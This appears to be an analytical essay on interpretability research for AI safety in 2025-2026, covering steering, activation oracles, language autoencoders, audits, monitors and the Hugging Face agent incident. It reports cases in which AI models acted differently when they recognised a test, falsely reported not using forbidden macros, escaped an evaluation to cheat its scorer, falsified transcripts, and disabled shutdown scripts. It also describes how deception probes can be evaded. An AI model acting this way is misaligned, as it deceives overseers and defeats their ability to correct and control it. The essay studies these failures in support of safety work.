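The effect also depended on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 always remarked that it was being tested, and steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent, compared with over 40 per cent for Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, which sometimes made it behave worse than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that the final model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests but that its character had also improved. That conclusion seems right, and it is more useful than either figure, zero or 8 per cent, on its own.

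Steering let the researchers change one suspected cause while keeping every prompt the same. More realistic tests are the obvious alternative, but realistic scenarios are hard to build, and rewriting one changes many things at once. Anthropic still called for better test environments, and wrote that understanding a model's behaviour in contrived tests, even perfectly, would probably not be enough. The steering work is the clearest case of white-box methods adding something to a release decision that transcripts could not. It needed no complete account of the model, and several of the steering directions came from simple pairs of sentences. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda put this work first among the case studies that influenced his thinking about how the field should proceed.

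### Asking questions of activations

Steering requires researchers to decide in advance what to look for. Newer tools describe activations in words, so an investigator can ask open questions or read the descriptions.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, copy activations from the model under study and insert them into a prompt for the oracle, alongside a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". The prompt contains a placeholder for each activation. If *h* is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and *v* is the one under study, the oracle continues from

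*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

The formula scales *v* to the length of *h* before adding it, so that activations from different sources have a comparable effect. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers, including questions about a model's instructions and tasks that involve predicting the text before or after an activation.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested their oracles on models with secrets that did not appear in the prompt. Some of these models would help a user guess a secret word but never state it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier white-box method. On a task with secret instructions, it scored 59 per cent against 52. The best black-box method, which was much cruder, had the model complete a user's message that began with words like "The secret is". The oracles matched or beat it on two of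 the three secret-keeping tasks. They therefore clearly improve on earlier ways of reading internals, but only partly on prompting.

Oracles are hard to evaluate because activations contain a good deal of information about the surrounding text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle could reconstruct that text and answer from it, as any language model could from the original. A right answer would then reveal nothing about the model's hidden computations. This is less of a problem for the secret-word test, because the word is not in the text.

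The wording of a question can also suggest an answer to the oracle. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewording changed the scores by up to 10 per cent in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, it gave a confident explanation about memorable brand names.

### Descriptions that no one asked for

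Natural language autoencoders avoid leading questions, because the describing model receives an activation and no question. The researchers score how well a second copy rebuilds the activations from the descriptions, using the share of the variation that the rebuilt versions capture:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the description was no more useful than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means the activation could be reconstructed perfectly from it. The study's autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions left out 20% to 40% of the variation in activations.

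A description can score well without being true or even readable. Two copies of a model that have never done this task produce nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This first stage alone gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, but it also means that the descriptions start out as another model's summaries.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to test how much the starting summaries matter. The autoencoders were fairly robust to some irrelevant statements. But when the starting summaries were entirely implausible, the finished autoencoder still reconstructed activations almost as accurately, even though 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. Its two models had apparently learned a private code in which false sentences carried information about the activations.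 A good reconstruction score is therefore no evidence that the words mean what they appear to mean.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer better evidence than the score. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French did little damage to the reconstructions, though it should have ruined them if the autoencoders relied on a code hidden in the wording. They also edited descriptions and used the difference between the original and edited reconstructions to steer the model. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number after a hint that even numbers would earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Steering with an edit that changed "reward" to "penalty" made odd numbers much more common, which suggests this part of the description referred to something the model was using. In a poetry example, a similar edit changed the planned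 rhyme only about half the time.

Readers can reduce the risk of being misled by relying more on broad themes than on details. For example, the description produced for a passage on Korean historical records may identify the subject correctly but name a source that the passage never mentions. A claim that recurs over several neighbouring words is also more likely to be true. However, the researchers established these rules by checking claims about the text, which anyone can read. Claims about what a model believes or intends are more valuable, but nobody can check them in the same way.

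### A lens for unspoken steps

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, produces single words instead of sentences. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, showing here how small changes in the numbers at one layer would affect those at a later stage of the model. The method averages these tables over many positions in many texts, multiplies an activation by the average, and passes the result through the model's normal last step, which turns numbers into words. The output is roughly the words that the activation would tend to make the model say, now or later. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* gives the example of asking a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model can answer "eight" without writing "spider", and the lens is meant to show that unwritten step.

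The lens outputs a list of words from a fixed calculation, which leaves less room for fabrication than a language model's output does, but the list can still contain noise. Some positions distort the average. The improved version that Anthropic reported in October 2026 sorts activations into groups, computes a separate table for each and largely discards the groups that give poor readouts. It found intermediate steps more reliably than two earlier lenses, but that comparison did not test whether it works better than asking the model to show its working.

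### Audits before release in 2026

Anthropic used these descriptions in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview system card, also lists analyses of the model's internals among the alignment tests. So the practice continued after the single experiment on Sonnet 4.5.

To measure the unspoken test recognition described earlier, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random words from each of Opus 4.6's responses and marked the response if the description of any of them mentioned being in an evaluation. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of responses were marked. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in writing, so monitoring its written reasoning alone would have missed the recognition.

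Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards test recognition and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic also generally lowered it. The percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they are not probabilities, because sampling more words would raise them. In a scenario about blackmail, the method flagged test recognition less often than the model stated it in writing, probably because the 50 sampled words rarely included the relevant passage.

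An easier method would be to ask the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work, but point out that the model might not work out the answer until it is asked, or could lie. These are good reasons to want a second method, but they don't show that the second method is more accurate. Comparing the two directly would take little effort.

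The descriptions have also helped explain odd behaviour that simpler tests had found. In one case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. This could have been deception, and the transcript alone could not have shown whether it was. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. An attribution graph also indicated that it had done the earlier calculation. In the descriptions, references to deception appeared only as the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to mislead.

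In one training transcript, Mythos Preview was under instructions not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. A careful reader of the code would have caught the false statement. The descriptions suggested a motive the model never wrote down, to mislead whatever program was grading the work.

### Monitors on live traffic

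An audit can take days, but a monitor has to check every conversation at a price the company will pay. Monitoring a model with a second one of similar ability could double running costs. A probe is far cheaper because it reuses activations the model has already computed. This lower cost, more than depth of understanding, is the main practical argument for reading internals in production.

Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and a probe catches 90 per cent of these but also flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations. In ten million conversations, it would find 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise about 100,000 false alarms. The probe would be far too unreliable to make the final judgement, but it would be useful as a filter, because a language model could then examine only the flagged conversations, using about a hundredth of the computation needed to examine them all. False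 alarms are a particular problem in computer security, where dangerous requests resemble ordinary programming work.

Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, though its team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. Goodfire has used SAE probes to detect personal information for the Japanese internet company Rakuten. There is much less public evidence about monitors than about audits. To judge the monitors, outsiders would need to know how many real problems they caught that other checks had missed, and how many false alarms staff had to read.

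Goodfire has not yet turned its October 2026 claims about readable neurons into a comparable safety product. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the company described its figures as coming from "preliminary audits" and said it had not begun full audits of models with trillions of parameters. The figures discussed earlier therefore measure how well people can label neurons, not how many dangerous models or conversations an auditor would catch.

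Deception probes look for signs of conflict between what a model represents as true or right and what it does. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that they therefore miss a model whose harmful behaviour fits its own values. He trained two models with the same procedure, one to be openly hostile and the other to regard its hostility as virtuous. He also proved that, if such a model's beliefs are complex enough, no probe that runs in a reasonable time can detect it much better than chance. The proof concerns an extreme case and does not show that real models are like this, but it is a reason not to interpret a negative result from a deception probe as evidence of good intentions.

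### The Hugging Face investigation

The largest public investigation of AI misbehaviour in 2026 relied on written records. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists its two main sources of data as more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts that included their written reasoning. Neither source contains activations. Henry searched all 91 pages of the report and did not find the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic".

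The written records showed that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their reasoning showed that most wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored so that they could cheat. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seldom seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer.

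OpenAI's own technical report also traced causes through written reasoning. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. Reviews of the reasoning from one training run showed that agents had increasingly explored systems they were not supposed to use, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. OpenAI responded by expanding its monitoring of written reasoning. It estimated that its current monitor, had it been running, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

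The investigators had no chance to try white-box methods on the main model, so this does not mean that those methods failed. METR could not even prompt the model. According to METR, as quoted in comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. The company had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. That was a sensible security measure, but it ruled out the kind of steering experiment that Anthropic had run on Sonnet 4.5.

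Examining the models' internals might have helped with some weaknesses of the written records. The agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated. There was also far too much text for people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR called "often-unreliable". One of these agents described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. Internals would have provided evidence that did not depend on what the agents wrote, but analysing them for more than a thousand very long transcripts would have been a large project. For this incident, reading the agents' reasoning in time would probably have helped more.

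## How the stated goals were scaled back in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, auditors got useful results from a partial understanding of models, and two of the leading interpretability teams decided that complete understanding should no longer be their main goal. Four statements show this change. The first two are the personal views of Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's team.

| Date and speaker | Dropped | Kept | Newly promised |
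|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, Nanda | Interpretability as a route to highly reliable detection of deception | Probes, debugging of odd behaviour, continued investment | One layer among several imperfect defences |
| September 2025, Nanda | A deep and reliable account of what a model is thinking | Most of the existing tools | A high chance of a moderate benefit |
| December 2025, Google DeepMind | Complete reverse-engineering as the team's goal; priority for SAEs | Skill in working with activations; SAEs for finding the unexpected | Measured progress on safety problems, with a payoff within about ten years |
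| December 2026, Anthropic | Full decomposition of models as the main focus | Basic science of how models think and generalise | Monitoring and investigations that affect safety at once or within 6 to 18 months |

### Nanda's change of mind

Amodei's "brain scan" essay prompted a May 2025 post in which Nanda argued that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. Nanda was answering a common argument, which he had once believed, that examiners have to look inside a deceptive model because it can fake its answers much more easily than its internal computations. He now thought the argument's proponents applied a double standard, because they rejected black-box methods for their flaws but assumed that researchers would overcome the flaws of interpretability. He later edited the post to acknowledge that Amodei had not explicitly called interpretability the only reliable route.

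Nanda listed several problems that he expected to last. The tools miss features, and researchers have no known correct answers to check their results against. Models seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of messy rules of thumb. A capable model might also learn to compute in ways that the tools cannot interpret. Above all, nobody knows whether an auditor must understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model to rule out deception. He suggested that "high reliability" might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, which he did not expect any current line of research to achieve against an AI far smarter than people.

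He still wanted interpretability as one defence among several, even if it was no more accurate than the others. This argument depends on interpretability making different mistakes from other methods. For example, if reading a model's written reasoning catches 80 per cent of dangerous plans, a probe catches half, and the two fail independently, together they miss 10 per cent of plans instead of 20. If the probe catches only plans that reading the reasoning would have caught anyway, it adds nothing. The Opus 4.6 audit supports the argument, because in several evaluations the activations suggested that the model recognised it was being tested, though it never wrote about it.

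In the May post, Nanda also asked whether researchers could steer a model into thinking it was not being tested. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 a few months later, which suggests that the modest programme could produce usable ideas quickly. Nanda made one large exception to his pessimism. He felt unable to predict what would happen if huge numbers of AI researchers worked on interpretability, and he thought they might well do so before superintelligence.

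In September, 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, released an interview with Nanda that Rob Wiblin had recorded in July. In his introduction, Wiblin calls the most ambitious vision "probably dead", because the barriers are too great to overcome before competition pushes companies to deploy AI at or above human level. According to the introduction, Nanda had gone from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

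Nanda may have changed priorities without concluding that complete understanding was impossible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that complete understanding would provide 100 units of safety and a useful set of partial tools would provide 10. If the partial tools have a 60 per cent chance of success, their expected value is 6 units. The expected value of pursuing complete understanding is 10 units at a 10 per cent chance of success, but only 3 at a 3 per cent chance. A researcher who lowered the estimate from 10 per cent to 3 would therefore switch to partial tools, although complete understanding was unlikely under both estimates. This makes a change of priorities weaker evidence about feasibility than it appears to be.

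### Google DeepMind's case for proxy tasks

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, the rest of Nanda's team joined him in scaling back their goals. Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that they had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, both their own and other people's. Besides superposition and the persistent errors of SAEs, they mentioned self-repair, in which switching off one part of a network to study it causes other parts to compensate, which spoils the experiment. Modern models also act over many steps and use outside tools, which makes what researchers have to explain far more complicated. Models designed to be interpretable had improved, but showed no sign of becoming efficient enough for the most capable systems.

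They could not rule out that more time and money would overcome these obstacles, and they did not ask everyone to stop. But they thought the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good by working on a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a safety goal nobody can test yet.

To choose a task, a team starts with a final goal, such as evaluating how well aligned future models are. It then picks an intermediate goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. The task is to find a current model with that problem and try to fix it, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. Before starting, the team should ask whether success would make it more confident of reaching the intermediate goal, and choose a different task if it wouldn't.

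A sensible-looking proxy can still mislead. In the post's example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would score perfectly on a benchmark but fail against a model that deceives strategically. Nanda and colleagues therefore want researchers to keep looking for ways that success on the task might not bring progress toward the goal. They also allow open-ended exploration within a time limit. They try to see within two weeks whether an idea is promising, and they advise against extending the limit more than once unless researchers have confirmed the finding on a task.

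The researchers recommend trying the simplest methods first. In one project, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that the computer would shut it down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but when the researchers read the model's written reasoning, they found that the model was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. They ended the investigation there, without using any white-box method. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation does not extend to every model.

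A proxy task can also test understanding. Nanda gave Wiblin an example from David Bau's research group, which had edited a language model to say that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the edited model gave train directions to Rome, so the group seemed to have replaced one fact with another. But later work found that if a prompt mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, such a model could answer "Rome". The edit had apparently boosted "Rome" so strongly that it overrode other facts. Of the two questions, only the one about Obama can test which explanation is right, because both explanations predict the train directions.

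### The team's account of its SAE work

Nanda and colleagues used their own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to explain why they wanted proxy tasks. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping to find a readable version of any activation. They designed SAEs with smaller reconstruction errors and confirmed that the method could be scaled up to leading models. But they could not say what a smaller error meant, because a perfect reconstruction was unrealistic and nobody knew how small the error had to be for any particular use. They felt that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* they had learned little about whether the whole approach would work.

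Besides the disappointing probes for harmful intent, the team got poor results when it used SAEs to make models forget dangerous knowledge. SAEs did reveal things that nobody had been looking for, such as a model's representation of whether it knows facts about a particular person or thing. The team still valued SAEs for discovery, but cut back its work on them because the method did not seem useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort.

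This criticism of the measure is convincing, but it is harder to say how much time a better measure would have saved. The team reported the probe comparison 17 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, and could not have run it until somebody had trained good SAEs on a suitable model. Some of the work that now looks misdirected was probably needed to discover the problem.

Another, less flattering explanation for the change is that a team inside a company has to show that it is useful. The post raises this possibility and denies it, saying that Google gives the team a lot of autonomy. Readers cannot check that, but people outside the big companies had already argued for the same approach, including Stephen Casper, whose 2023 critique proposed a similar standard. Academic work has moved in the same direction. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026), an agenda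 from Oxford, says that interpretability methods "rarely connect understanding to action" and proposes a system that would let experts in other subjects question a model and order corrections without knowing how AI works.

### Anthropic's new priorities

In an update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey described a shift over the previous year. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving tractable. Lindsey also gave several reasons for the shift that concern the need for interpretability more than its progress.

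One reason was that written reasoning had become a less reliable guide to what models were thinking. Anthropic saw this in Claude Mythos 5.2, which needs to write out much less than earlier Claude models did, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another was that models had begun attacking real people's systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and someone had to explain why to the public as well as to engineers. Lindsey's team had recently worked on several investigations of such incidents, including one that occurred during cyber testing by the British AI Security Institute. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey also wants to predict how a training method will affect a model's alignment before anyone uses it.

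The period of 6 to 18 months runs from June 2027 to June 2028. That deadline is much shorter than those in the older claims, but the promised result is vague. Lindsey promised research that is "likely to impact AI safety work", and Anthropic already runs monitors based on its activation-to-text tools, so almost any continued use could count as success. A harder test would be whether the monitors catch serious problems that other checks miss.

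Lindsey's programme is also less tied to proxy tasks than Google DeepMind's. According to Nanda and colleagues, who discussed this with him in 2025, Lindsey's team starts with an interesting question and experiments freely until it finds out what is going on. Lindsey found objective tasks useful for checking the final result but not very helpful before that, and was wary of focusing on them too much. Both teams now want safety-relevant results soon, but they disagree about how closely to measure research before it produces them.

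### Old failures and new demands

The teams' attitudes to written reasoning help to show whether they changed course because the old approach had failed or because different work was now needed.

In 2025, written reasoning was a reason to do less white-box research. Nanda told Wiblin that the ability to read a model's thoughts in English was "so convenient, yet it is also very fragile", and in the Gemini case reading them was enough to answer the question. By December 2026, Lindsey feared that written reasoning was becoming less useful and considered white-box monitoring more urgent. Google DeepMind's team therefore dropped the goal of complete reverse-engineering while written reasoning was working well, and Anthropic's team dropped it while written reasoning was getting worse. Both teams reported disappointment with the old approach, which can explain both decisions, whereas the decline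 of written reasoning can't explain Google DeepMind's.

New demand better explains what Anthropic's team took up. Monitoring and incident investigations would have appealed to the team in 2026 even if circuit tracing had gone well, and with limited staff it might have postponed the larger project to do them. But Lindsey's remark about difficulty suggests that the project was not going well enough to compete with that work for staff.

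The two teams read the same papers and talk to each other, so their decisions should not count as independent judgments of the ambitious goal. Nanda and colleagues opened their post with the Sonnet 4.5 work by Lindsey's team and thanked Lindsey for comments on a draft. Both teams also believe that very powerful AI may arrive soon, which makes slow research less attractive whether or not it would eventually succeed. Nanda and colleagues would want quick feedback even if such AI were 20 years away, but they give extra weight to work that becomes useful within two to five years.

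If models write down even less of their reasoning, demand for white-box monitors will rise, but these monitors do not require a complete account of a model. The ambitious goal of producing such an account is more likely to return if doing so becomes much easier, for instance because AI agents do most of the work.

### Curiosity and breakthroughs

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to the way Google DeepMind's team chooses problems. He argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that it is nearly impossible to predict how a breakthrough will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and then considering only plans that would work within ten years.

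Ngo later sorted safety work into three kinds. The first mainly produces evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. The second is engineering that makes models better aligned without explaining much. The third, which he wanted more of, is science that might show something fundamental about intelligence and would let people know in advance whether a safety method will work. He thought ambitious interpretability had been an attempt at this third kind. He saw pragmatic interpretability as nominally engineering but thought it could drift into persuasion. For example, a project to stop models from acting differently in tests might end up as a way to produce alarming demonstrations.

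Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that monitoring models' written reasoning or controlling what they can do might be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Shah granted that people might not know beforehand whether such methods would be enough. He also said that Ngo's "engineering" includes much of what most people call science. Ngo agreed that engineering might reduce the risk, but thought this would take luck and that such work can also do harm.

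Ngo's examples, Newton and Darwin, are weak evidence for a policy, because we remember them for succeeding. To compare the two approaches, we would also need to count the curious people who spent ten years on something that led nowhere. Ngo's point about deadlines is stronger. A rule that ends most projects after two weeks without promising results will end some good ones, and nobody will find out which. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and report that they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. They want part of the field to continue with it, but expect there to be too much of it already, because researchers enjoy it.

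The dispute is therefore partly about how many people work on reverse-engineering. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research in 2025, estimated the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people. Its list of names included Chris Olah and Leo Gao. A sizeable group therefore remained after Google DeepMind withdrew. Nanda and colleagues found it hard to tell whether reverse-engineering was overcrowded, since many people who talk about it may be doing something less ambitious.

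Gao, whose team at OpenAI trained the sparse models described earlier, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* four days after Google DeepMind's post. The strongest support for its defence of full understanding comes from those models. A few of their circuits had been explained completely, and the next question was whether this would scale. Google DeepMind objected to the cost, which was indeed very high for the sparse models. But that objection is less final than one of principle, particularly in a field where computation and research labour have been getting cheaper. Gao's side can also point out that a partial account cannot provide assurance, even if it improves many audits.

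### Whether measured tasks crowd out understanding

Other critics worry about letting measured tasks decide which projects continue. A project can easily improve a score, such as the share of hidden flaws an auditor finds, without teaching researchers anything true about a model, or the reverse. Methods that use activations also take more resources than prompting, yet the two compete directly on a measured task. If scores alone decide, the methods that survive will be those that beat prompting, whether or not they explain anything.

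Natural language autoencoders, for example, have helped auditors, but they use one network that people do not understand to describe another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description. Ngo sees a precedent in the history of AI. He thinks early AI researchers were trying to understand thought, and that deep learning researchers put this on hold to pursue measures that were easier to read. He concedes that it is easy to fit such a story to events afterwards.

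Nanda and colleagues concede that their new programme is not really mechanistic interpretability, and say they don't mind what people call it. But they deny that measurement excludes understanding, because a researcher who claims to understand a behaviour can predict what will stop it and then check. This is a good answer for explanations of particular behaviours, as the Eiffel Tower case shows, but a poor one for assurance. A team that moved from explaining 20 per cent of a model to explaining 40 per cent might see no improvement on any current task, and would probably have cancelled the work if it had judged progress only by such tasks.

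### Goodfire's optimism and Hendrycks's "I told you so"

Cammarata's October 2026 essay challenges the teams' diagnosis. If neurons were readable all along, much of the disappointment since 2023 is about a detour through SAEs. Researchers could return to studying neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running large numbers of experiments. He considers the outlook "far better" than he had feared.

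That would remove superposition, the obstacle that Nanda and colleagues listed first, but not self-repair or the complexity of models that act over many steps. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the finding applies to the leading companies' unpublished designs, which testingthewaters regretted while admiring the work. Readable neurons might help pragmatic researchers just as much. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training, so anyone who wants quick results can use neurons and skip the training. Anthropic published that finding ten days before Lindsey's update, so it did not prevent the change of priorities.

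Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called Google DeepMind's change of course "entirely foreseeable". He thanked Nanda for announcing it, since most people change direction quietly, and blamed the safety community for deferring too much to admired researchers, Olah in particular. Hendrycks had already left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, his 2021 list of research priorities, and had criticised the approach in later writing. Casper and Segerie had also published detailed doubts in 2023.

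Hendrycks deserves credit for disagreeing early and in public. Even so, the bet was not necessarily a mistake. Anthropic had described it as risky in 2023, and a long shot can be worth trying even if it fails. His complaint is stronger when it is about proportion. If the chance of success was small, it is fair to ask why one approach took up so much of a young field's talent for years. His explanation is deference, which fits the way shared expectations attract people who are partly responding to one another. However, leaving the subject off a list in 2021 did not predict that probes would do well or that SAEs would lose to them.

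### How the teams now describe their old goals

Lindsey writes that the Anthropic team's agenda was "aimed at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". This matches the aim Elhage and colleagues gave in their 2021 paper, "attempting to reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by transformers". But Lindsey leaves out the hedges that accompanied the aim at the time, such as "If this were possible" and "risky bet". Someone who reads only the update could mistake Anthropic's reduced investment in a risky project for the abandonment of a firm plan.

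Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that they gave up "the ambitious goal of complete reverse-engineering", but they also say in a footnote that SAEs have far too much error to count as reverse-engineering and describe a model's representations rather than its mechanisms. By that definition, the team's SAE research, its largest project of 2024, was at most preparation for the goal. The project's failure is therefore indirect evidence about whether complete reverse-engineering can work, and the team's daily work may have changed less than the announcement suggests.

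The team's recollection about measurement is well supported by the record. In a 2024 discussion under Bushnaq's post about SAE errors, Nanda wrote that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality", though he guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway. His team was using the measure he doubted to track progress that same year. In the same discussion, Gao proposed measuring understanding more directly, by judging SAEs partly on whether people could state exactly when each feature activates. Nanda's team eventually chose to measure usefulness instead.

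## Scoring the dated claims

People can score a promise only if its believers and doubters would agree, when the date arrives, on whether it came true. Researchers working on sparse autoencoders lacked an agreed measure of success, and many of the field's public promises lack one too. Anthropic's goal that interpretability would "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027 is ambiguous in several ways. The date is the easiest ambiguity to settle, yet the goal could fall due in less than four weeks or in nearly thirteen months, depending on whether "by 2027" means by the start or the end of that year.

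### What the 2027 goal could mean

"Interpretability" might mean only methods that explain a model's computations, such as circuit tracing, or any method that reads activations, including probes that don't explain those computations. The score also depends on whether the tool has to find the problem unaided. An auditor who questions a model and reads its activations may report a flaw that the questions alone would have exposed. A strict judge would credit interpretability only with flaws that the auditor would miss without it.

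Defining "reliably" requires both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, because a tool that flags every model catches every problem. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a question about tools for detecting deception by 2027, titled *AI honesty #3*. Its creator said in the comments that catching 30 per cent of deceptions with almost no false alarms would count, and that catching 1 per cent would not. A tool that caught 30 per cent would be useful, but it would miss too many deceptions to be called reliable.

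Smith and Chughtai (2025) also point out that testing a deception detector requires clearly labelled examples of a model being honest and being deceptive. Researchers can plant a flaw in a model and label it, but they have few labelled cases of deception that a model developed on its own.

Whether a tool detects "most" problems depends on which problems are listed and how they are counted. Amodei's list for the brain scan included deception, power-seeking, jailbreak weaknesses and a model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses, "and much more". "Most" could mean most of these kinds of problem, or most individual problems across all kinds. If individual problems are counted and harmless bad habits greatly outnumber deceptive plans, a tool could find most problems but hardly any of the dangerous ones.

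Anthropic could easily have said whether it meant 1 January or 31 December 2027, since its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a public list of the company's safety goals, gives exact dates.

### One audit, two verdicts

Suppose an independent group publishes an audit in November 2027. It has planted one flaw in each of 100 models and left another 100 clean (these numbers are invented). Auditors examine every model first without access to its internals, then with access. With access, they find everything they found without it.

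| Kind of flaw | Planted | Found without internals | Found with internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd habits | 60 | 45 | 51 |
| Jailbreak weaknesses | 20 | 12 | 13 |
| Deception | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| Power-seeking | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 58 | 70 |

On a generous reading, Anthropic met its goal, because auditors with interpretability tools found 70 per cent of the flaws before the end of 2027. A stricter judge would object that they found most of the flaws in only two of the four categories and missed two-thirds of the deception. Without the tools, the auditors would have missed 42 flaws, and the tools helped them find only 12 of those. The audit was also ten months late if the deadline was 1 January.

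Suppose the auditors also wrongly reported flaws in 8 of the 100 clean models. As with monitors, whether that error rate is tolerable depends largely on how common serious flaws are. If 1 model in 20 has one, then among 1,000 models the auditors would correctly flag 35 of the 50 flawed models and wrongly flag 76 of the 950 sound ones. Fewer than a third of the flagged models would be flawed.

Neither judge has made a mistake, but anyone who has already seen the results can choose the reading that suits them. People therefore need to agree on a reading before the audit.

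### Scoring a probability

An agreed test settles whether something happened. Scoring the person who predicted it also requires a probability. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the probability given to each event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 80 per cent scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

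A hope or a goal usually has no *p*, because someone who hopes for a result may think it 5 or 95 per cent likely. A reader can supply a number, but then the score depends on the reader's choice. For example, Amodei would "bet strongly" on reliable diagnosis within 5 to 10 years. If it doesn't arrive, he scores 0.49 with "strongly" read as 70 per cent and 0.81 with it read as 90 per cent.

### Casper's ten predictions

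On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper published probabilities for ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might do. The paper, on the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, came out later that month. The list below paraphrases the one in the Manifold market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

| What the paper might do | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
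| Have people check whether features look coherent | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| Change behaviour with hand-picked features | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
| Fine-tune a model through its SAE better than standard methods do | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| Show that running a model through its SAE removes unwanted abilities | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
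| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| Find and fix a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Detect abnormal inputs by their reconstruction error | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| Train a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
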